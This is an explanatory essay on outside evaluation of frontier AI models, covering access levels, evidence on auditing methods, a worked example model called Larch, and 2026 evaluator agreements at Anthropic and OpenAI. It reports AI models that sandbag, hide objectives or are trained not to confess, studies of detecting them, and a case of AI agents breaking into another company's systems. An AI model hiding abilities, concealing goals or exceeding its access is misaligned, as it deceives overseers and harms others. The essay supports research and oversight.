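Time limits how much an evaluator can do with the other two. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An owner in a hurry can compensate a little by sharing token probabilities, which make results more precise for the same number of questions. But a longer test doesn't fully replace deeper access. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, an evaluator could ask questions for months without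 finding the phrase.

From these dimensions, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions before release; checkpoints; a version without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; token probabilities; responses of the filters | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom measure of error; full access to the filters |
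| Information | Mostly minimal, with more on safeguards | Tool and sampling settings; evaluation methods | Detailed data breakdown; agent design; full evaluation reports; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | No change | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps where release depends on the results |

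The summary labels for the access levels do not always match what the levels include. Charnock and colleagues label the information in AL1 "minimal", but it includes the design and performance of safeguard filters, which counts as substantial on their own disclosure scale. They label the information in AL2 "substantial", but its entry on training data is the same as AL1's. They also say AL1 gives too little time to design new tests, although it allows as many days as AL2. None of the levels includes training code, so they are of little use for checking how an owner trained its model.

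### The EU Code's standard

Charnock and colleagues drew up the levels partly to interpret the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. The code requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean any of three things, and each access level corresponds to one of them:

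- "best practice", meaning what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks (AL1);
- "the state of the art", meaning the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice (AL2);
- "more innovative" methods that go further still (AL3).

The code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. It also lists materials that evaluators should get where appropriate, such as the training data, the model's standing instructions and past evaluation results.

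AL1 would probably seldom be enough. The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale harm from such models. Under the mapping above, AL2 is therefore the usual starting point. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the minimum, but they warn that neither best practice nor the state of the art necessarily satisfies the code.

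Charnock and colleagues' mapping also depends on what companies have made public. They place fine-tuning and token probabilities in AL2 because developers have offered these to outsiders before, though not necessarily together or for the same model. If companies began offering less access, a standard based on their practice could fall too. Charnock and colleagues accept that private arrangements may differ from public ones and that readers can disagree about what the code requires.

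### Whether deeper access finds more

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than ask a model questions and read its answers. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so questioning can show that a problem exists, but even a million harmless answers don't rule one out. A developer who knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

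Deeper access helps auditors in several ways. They can fine-tune the model, which can undo its safety training. With gradients, they can calculate which change to an input would push the model towards failure, which is more efficient than guessing. Documents about the training process can point to likely problems, for instance if the people who rated the model's answers came from a narrow group.

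In principle, a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a program can't determine from the model's activations whether a user said they were liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to that information. This result is stronger evidence than a list of neutral answers. But the program may be bad at reading activations, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.

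Others put more weight on the advantages of black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system and works whatever the model's internal design. The paper goes too far in claiming that such tests are guaranteed to reflect the system's behaviour, since customers may be using a different version from the one tested. Deeper access also increases the damage from a leak, although structured access reduces this risk. An auditor may also not use the extra access, or may use it badly.

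Researchers can test the last point by training a fault into a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams this task, and three found the hidden objective. With only four teams, one different result would have changed the success rate by 25 percentage points.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team the same five models twice, with more access the second time. Two of the models were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations, but not train them. It judged one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and declared only one model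 fit for release, which was sandbagging.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers to a test. It now judged two of the five models correctly. It cleared one harmless model and caught the sandbagging model it had missed, because that model's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct answer. But it became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which it had previously judged correctly. The team ran out of time before training that model on the task where it was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that such training would have exposed it.

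An improvement from one to two is weak evidence on its own, since there was only one team and it had more time as well as more access. The finding about training is stronger. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test was enough to restore both sandbagging models to full performance. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so a rise in scores doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to an owner who wants to know the worst a model can do, because the higher score is useful whatever caused it. Taylor and colleagues caution that artificially trained sandbaggers may be easier to restore than models that hide abilities for reasons of their own.

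The team made little use of the activations. Relying on deception probes would have somewhat improved its judgements, but the probes also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits, and the team didn't trust the probes. Charnock and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for white-box access, yet the method that helped most was ordinary fine-tuning, which they classify as grey-box.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale by using an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

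| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three other ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that someone else began, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

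The three most successful tools needed no view of the model's internals, but they did need permissions that ordinary chat doesn't give, such as writing the first words of the model's answer. An owner can grant these at little risk. The permissions alone made no difference, and the agent did better only when a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for it.

The white-box tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on those most strongly trained not to confess, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. They sometimes made a clear difference, as when a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics let the agent detect a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs instead of one. With each of two helper-based prompting tools, the agent detected the bias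 in 15 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditing agent often left one of its tools unused and that some others misled it, problems an owner might expect with human auditors too. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did. Models whose activations had been altered to make them more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating these.

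Casper and colleagues may still be right about white-box access despite these results. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a human expert or a stronger agent might get more out of the same tools. The main results come from versions of one 70-billion-weight model, and deliberately added faults may look different inside a model from accidental ones. Still, the evidence favours owners offering flexible prompting and fine-tuning before a view of the internals. A researcher who asks for activations should explain which method will use them and how it has performed on known faults.

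### Three requests for Larch

A university group wants to know whether Larch favours men when employers use it to screen job applications. It asks for the API, the weights and the training data. The study is about Larch's answers, so Larch's owner removes the weights and training data from the request. With the API alone, the group can still measure a bias but may not be able to explain it.

The group plans to submit the same applications under men's and women's names and count how often Larch recommends an interview. If Larch recommends about half of the applicants, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*), where *n* is the number of applications for each sex and the answers are treated as independent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 19,200 applications for each sex, or 38,400 in all. At 600 tokens each, that is 23 million tokens, so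 the group needs automated access and perhaps free credits.

With token probabilities, the study would need fewer queries. If Larch answers only "yes" or "no", the group can read the probability of "yes" directly instead of estimating it from many sampled answers. This is less simple if Larch writes out its reasoning first, because the probability then depends on that reasoning.

The owner grants:

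- sampling through the API, with token probabilities;
- one fixed version of Larch until the study is finished;
- the standing instructions that employers' versions use.

If the group finds no difference, it can conclude only that Larch treated these applications alike. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. If the group does find a bias, it can make a second request for the data documentation or the criteria the owner used to reward answers.

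**A biological-misuse test.** A non-profit evaluator asks whether Larch could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Because the owner may release the weights, the test has to cover what Larch could do after being retrained. Testing through the ordinary API would mainly measure how well Larch refuses.

The evaluator therefore needs a version without safety training, with the filters off, and permission to fine-tune it. Access to that version without fine-tuning wouldn't be enough, because a model that answers every question may still perform below its ability, and questioning alone didn't reliably reveal this in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. The evaluator can send training examples to the owner's servers and test the result there, so it doesn't need a copy of the weights.

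It also asks for the biological topics that the owner removed from the training data, and for the methods and results of the owner's own tests. These show where to concentrate and what the owner may have missed. It needs at least twenty working days because it has to design the training examples as well as the questions.

This is close to AL2. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for models with very large jumps in ability when the release decision depends on the results, which may apply to Larch. The white-box tools added little in the experiments, so the owner can reasonably begin with AL2, as long as it agrees in advance what would trigger a move to AL3. One trigger might be a score that keeps rising with more fine-tuning, because the evaluator wouldn't yet have found the upper limit.

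Larch's owner reports a high score on a public mathematics test of 1,000 questions and says it removed the questions from the training data. An auditor wants to verify that the questions were removed.

Sampling can disprove the claim but not confirm it. If Larch completes several questions word for word when given only the first half of each, they were almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, they may still have been in the data without Larch memorising them.

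Reading a random sample of the training data wouldn't help much either. If the auditor reads 3,000 documents and finds no test questions, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all documents contain one. In a collection of 10 billion documents, that could still be 10 million. The auditor needs to search the whole collection for all 1,000 questions, including near matches, because an exact search would miss a question with one number changed. The owner can run the search on its own machines and return only the matching passages.

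The auditor then has to establish that Larch was trained on this collection, since the owner could have cleaned it afterwards. If the owner recorded a digital fingerprint of each data file during training (a short code that changes when the file changes), the auditor can compare these with fingerprints of the files it searched. The auditor also needs evidence that the owner made these records during the training run. Without reliable records, it could ask the owner to repeat a short part of the training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This requires the training code and settings, which come under stricter conditions as replication material.

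This auditor needs more access to training data than AL2 provides, but doesn't need fine-tuning, activations or information about safeguards. If the owner offered only AL1, AL2 or AL3, the auditor would get either too little access or far too much.

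## Choosing researchers and agreeing terms

Larch's owner now has three requests and knows roughly how much access each one needs. It still has to decide whether the researchers who made them are right for the work, and to agree with them on money, secrecy and publication. Both sides should settle these terms before the work starts, because an evaluator who has already found something embarrassing is in a weak position to negotiate the right to publish it.

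### Two current arrangements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same promise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

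Anthropic explained its approach on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Six staff from METR, the only organisation in this tier, have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

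OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and gave each a separate task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tough tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.
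- METR will look for behaviour the company did not intend in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after post-training.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
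|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under the September commitment | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Access | Rises by tier; METR has roughly what internal risk teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, depending on the task |
| Off limits | For METR: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages; for Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
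| Talking to employees | Employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce speak to staff OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Publishing | Lowest tier needs approval; middle and top tiers do not | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redactions | In the upper two tiers, evaluators can challenge them in public; for METR, only narrow categories set in advance | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
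| What employees say | Covered by the general rules above | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Evaluators also have conditions. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR also wants outside researchers to have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to the training code and the company's simulation tools.

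More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They ask for:

- evaluators that no leading AI company owns, governs, pays according to the findings, or does other significant business with;
- several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to report where they disagree;
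- openness about methods, findings, access and terms, and direct contact with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter did not commit its signatories to refuse worse terms. Transluce's chief executive signed it in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted an agreement with OpenAI that falls well short of the letter's conditions. An evaluator may get no access if it insists on every condition, but if it accepts too little, it gives credibility to a test it could not do properly.

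### Who may apply, and who selects

Anthropic says that evaluators of the most capable models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independence means that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money or for their operations. Applicants can bring expertise and independence, but only the model's owner can grant sufficient access and the freedom to publish. An owner that uses this list to screen applicants should therefore also check that its own contract provides both.

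An owner should also ask how well the applicant protects secrets, since each new recipient is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) reported two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. An owner shouldn't count such disclosures against an applicant, because one that reports no incidents may have had some that it didn't detect or disclose.

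A researcher's formal status is a poorer guide than their test plan. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, note that some EU laws define external researchers by their affiliation with a research organisation such as a university. This can exclude people at organisations that also do advocacy, who are more likely to work on social impact. A group that campaigns for equal pay, for instance, could equally have run the hiring study of Larch. The owner can ask such a group for its test plan and judge the application on that.

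Few organisations can do the most sensitive work. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, says the supply of outside assessors who can work rigorously and securely is small. Its members have an interest in saying so, because a shortage gives them a reason to keep the number of assessors low. But the same few organisations do keep appearing. METR, for example, works for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

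At present, a model's owner chooses who evaluates it. Experts told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team in many cases. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to do background checks on people who will handle unreleased models. But a right to refuse anyone without explanation would also let a company keep out a known critic. A contract can prevent this by limiting refusals to stated security grounds and letting the evaluator publish the number of refusals.

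Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

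METR reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Readers can then discount a conclusion, but they can't tell by how much. In a small field, excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might also exclude most of the people who understand the work. Using several evaluators, as the letter requests, is a more practical safeguard, provided that they don't all come from the same circle. An owner could pair METR with an organisation in another country or discipline, and let each see where the other disagrees.

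Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company acknowledges the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic chose and invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. The two arrangements also differ in staff numbers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, whose comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the six evaluators will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

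An earlier investigation supports Krell's point about volume. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site, and six in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Generous access is therefore of limited use unless the agreement also provides enough people and time to read the material disclosed.

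### Who pays

The model's owner is the obvious one to pay for outside research, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. METR avoids company money by relying on donations, and it accepts none from employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update, so its income doesn't depend on pleasing a company. Much of its work still does, because METR accepts free access and tokens from the companies and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

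Most organisations can't raise that much. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic states in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

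Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use models in practice. It is also a conflict of interest, because a firm that sells AI projects has little to gain from reporting that a leading model is unsafe. The partnership may break the open letter's rule against other significant business, depending on how much business the two companies do together. Anthropic admits that someone else should ideally pay, but this doesn't make the present arrangement more independent.

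Goodfire's work with OpenAI raises a similar question. Goodfire will use its own commercial platform, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. His newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count as less of an outside check than a study whose main readers are outside the company.

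An owner that has to pay an evaluator can fix the fee in advance and pay it in full whatever the evaluator concludes. This meets the letter's condition on payment, but the evaluator may still feel pressure to please the owner in the hope of another contract. The owner can reduce that pressure by paying for several years at once, or by giving the money to a separate body that chooses the evaluator. For the hiring study, the main cost to Larch's owner is API credit. The owner can grant all the credit on the first day so that it can't cut off the supply if early results look bad.

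### What stays confidential

Anthropic withholds customer data, material protected by lawyer-client privilege, and model architecture from METR. Few people would object to withholding customer data, but withholding architecture is harder to settle because it can be relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic fears leaks, since its evaluators may also work for competitors, but Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The company being evaluated therefore judges whether the evaluator's reason is sufficient.

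Evaluators can make these restrictions less necessary by handling secrets well. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to available only within one project. Information about unreleased models is at the most restricted end:

- Only researchers working on the evaluation know which developer is involved, what the model can do, or when the tests will take place.
- They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.
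- Only they can put questions to the model or see its answers.
- They work in a separate, secret copy of the evaluation code.

METR also restricts most of its services to approved devices, monitors its systems for unusual activity, and has outside experts test its security at least once a year. New staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry's title on a meeting-room screen, or a bet in a public prediction market on something they know from work. Even telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model can reveal which models it can access.

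METR's six-person team at Anthropic is separate from the rest of METR. Even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the team can't freely ask the colleague who knows most about a problem.

Confidentiality can also harm the public. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to a certain ability. If a company's public claims are misleading, the people best able to correct them may have to stay silent until they can publish an official report.

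A much shorter agreement is enough for most studies. The group that tests Larch for hiring bias sees only the model's answers, token probabilities and some standing instructions, so the owner may need to protect just the instructions. The biological-misuse evaluator needs a longer agreement because it will work with a version of Larch that hasn't been trained to refuse. The owner should name the people who may use this version, keep it on the owner's machines, and agree with the evaluator on who will delete the training examples and dangerous answers afterwards.

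Confidentiality terms also determine whom an evaluator can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report that a manager ignored a failed test would therefore have to be made known to OpenAI first. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

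Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object that these rules make it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, which could discourage other employees from talking, whether or not the dismissals were justified. The risk the three describe doesn't depend on their motives, though they may have a grievance. METR's condition that interviews be private would remove most of that risk. An owner worried about leaks can still forbid employees to discuss a few listed subjects, as Anthropic does, and let them discuss the rest.

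### Who may publish

Evaluators' publication rights have improved, at least for METR. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement, described METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots that lacked the formal arrangements and access commitments METR wanted. By the time of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had no right under their agreements with METR to approve the industry-wide publication. But later, in October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had become more flexible during the talks.

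A right to approve publication is the most damaging control, because readers never learn what the owner suppressed and can't interpret the reports that do appear, which may be only the favourable ones. Anthropic keeps this right in its lowest tier, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. A narrow first project is a sensible way to test whether two organisations can work together, but narrowing the access already limits the owner's risk, so the owner has less need to control the conclusions.

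A right to redact does less harm if the contract limits it. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories that both know in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is broader and lets OpenAI ask for the removal of any confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

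Apollo faces a further restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the system's records, or if OpenAI formally attests that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but can't report the engineer's claim. OpenAI can therefore keep an accurate statement out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless the records show the same thing. The rule has a fair purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a report shouldn't repeat gossip, but a better rule would have let OpenAI publish a denial next to the claim.

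Readers may see an evaluator's conclusion without the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this matters especially for the danger that people lose control of AI, because the science is young and has no settled methods for measuring that danger. Companies also don't usually make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A verdict therefore depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, which other researchers can't improve on without seeing the evidence. Anthropic replies in effect that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and asks them to publish reasoned conclusions.

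Instructions for getting around a safeguard should stay private, but the number of tests, the failure rate and the method usually don't need to. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report used a helpful practice for evidence that does stay private. Anthropic had given METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees, and METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on this private evidence, so that readers could see which conclusions they had to take on trust.

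The agreement needs a separate clause on timing, since an owner can suppress a report by taking months to read it. The open letter's signatories want a time limit on redaction. Larch's owner could give itself ten working days to request specific cuts, after which the evaluator may publish. For the biological test, the owner might allow itself longer, because a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon. The evaluator could still immediately publish a short notice stating that the test took place and when the full report is due.

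### Who settles disputes

Under both companies' terms, an evaluator's main remedy when it disagrees with a decision is to complain in public. METR can object to a redaction, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Because a public complaint from a respected evaluator is embarrassing, the company has a reason to behave reasonably. But readers can't judge who is right without seeing the disputed passage. An evaluator may also hesitate to complain about a company that controls its access to the next model.

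The open letter also calls for evaluators to be able to speak promptly to the company's board without going through management, and to have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits. The board can overrule a manager who is hiding a bad result, but access to it is less useful if the board itself wants the product launched.

Disputes about access need a different solution from disputes about text, because a study may fail while the two sides argue. A contract for Larch could include these terms:

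- The owner answers each request for additional material within three working days and gives its reason in writing.
- A person whom both sides have accepted in advance, and who may read confidential material, rules on refusals and redactions.
- Each day that the owner delays access extends the deadline by a day.
- The owner can end the agreement early only for a breach of security or confidentiality, and the evaluator can publish the stated reason.

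The last term answers part of Gyges's objection that METR's authority lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to. But the owner can still decline to renew the agreement unless a law, or another party with power over the owner, prevents it.

### Whether the terms keep the September promise

OpenAI's critics have a strong case that its agreements don't provide employee-like access. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. The projects are short and cover narrow subjects. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is less extensive than the broad survey of misbehaviour that METR proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of the original idea.

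Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defends the agreements by describing the access as deep and as covering some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems among the materials assessors can receive, depending on the project. That is more access than OpenAI described in its earlier *Strengthening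 safety with external testing*, where outside teams mostly ran their own tests on early versions of a model.

These replies show that the agreements are useful, but not that they fulfil the promise. A company can give outsiders a Slack account without industry standards. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the projects reasonable as a first step towards broader ones, which is close to the fairest reading. OpenAI could defend them more easily if it called them pilots and published a date for the next stage.

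Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer, since the team has access to internal systems and broad freedom to talk to staff, and the company can't veto its findings. It still isn't complete, because architecture is off limits by default and the other partners have much less access than METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has said its report will describe the scope and limits of its work, so readers should be able to compare the terms with what happened.

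### Researchers without a partnership

Most outside researchers will never work on site at an AI company. They use the same products as everyone else, often without telling the company. Harrington and Vermeulen used desk research and interviews to examine how six developers treated these researchers in 2024: OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection.

The companies chose who joined their access programmes, and could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed little commercial threat. They didn't always staff the selection process adequately or make it transparent enough. Some offered researchers cheaper API access, but a thorough study could still cost too much for a small group. Most also told researchers too little about when they changed a model or its filters, which made experiments hard to repeat.

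Researchers can also lose their accounts for testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Someone who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison sends the same messages as someone who wants to make it, and the company's enforcement system may treat both the same way. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' rules allowed the companies to suspend or close such accounts, and that few offered an adequate appeal. They recommend a fast-track appeal for researchers. An owner could also let researchers register an account and a test plan beforehand, but shouldn't make registration a condition of protection, because some researchers need to see what an ordinary user would see.

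Legal risk is a separate problem. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against people who follow certain rules while looking for faults. The existing promises may be too weak to stop researchers from avoiding risky subjects, Harrington and Vermeulen conclude. Many companies borrow the idea from computer security, where a fault is typically a way to break into a system. A researcher who shows that Larch prefers male applicants hasn't broken into anything, and may not be covered. A useful policy would therefore:

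- include tests for bias, dangerous answers and other harmful behaviour, as well as security faults;
- promise neither to sue nor to close the account of someone who acts in good faith;
- define good faith by conduct, such as avoiding other people's data and reporting urgent dangers promptly;
- allow publication after a fixed period, even if the owner hasn't repaired the fault.

A company's promise not to take legal action against researchers binds only that company. Prosecutors and other companies can still take action, so researchers with no legal department would also benefit from protection in law.

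Harrington and Vermeulen's most ambitious proposal is for policymakers to set up an access programme run by an independent intermediary. The intermediary would replace the model's owner in judging who qualifies and whether a project deserves access. This would address the complaint that companies choose their own examiners, though it would require public money and staff who understand the models. The intermediary would also need power over the owners, who could otherwise agree to its decisions and then delay carrying them out.

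Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act already lets researchers request data from large online platforms to study large-scale risks. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, vet the applications. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The law covers AI models only indirectly, when a very large platform or search engine builds one into its service. Before the detailed rules existed, the groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used Article 40(4) to ask Microsoft for data, including how the public used its Copilot assistant.

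Access to the models themselves has improved in 2026, but mainly for organisations that companies invited in. The Forum's letter mentions AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations that some evaluators have begun to use. Its signatories warn, however, that embedded evaluators can't replace broader access for independent researchers. A university group that wants to test a model still depends largely on an ordinary account and the company's goodwill.

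### Duties and official powers that limit the owner's choice

The European Commission has the strongest power over an owner that wants to choose its own examiners. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when documents aren't enough to show whether the provider is complying, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. They don't give any particular researcher a right of access, and the EU's code of practice binds only its signatories.

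California relies more on public disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the authorities, so they can raise these concerns outside a company's list of approved contacts.

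Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, but whether they are independent in practice will still depend on who picks and pays the auditor.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cites its four agreements as support for that commitment, and Anthropic mentions the accord alongside its work with METR. Either company could end these arrangements without breaking a law.

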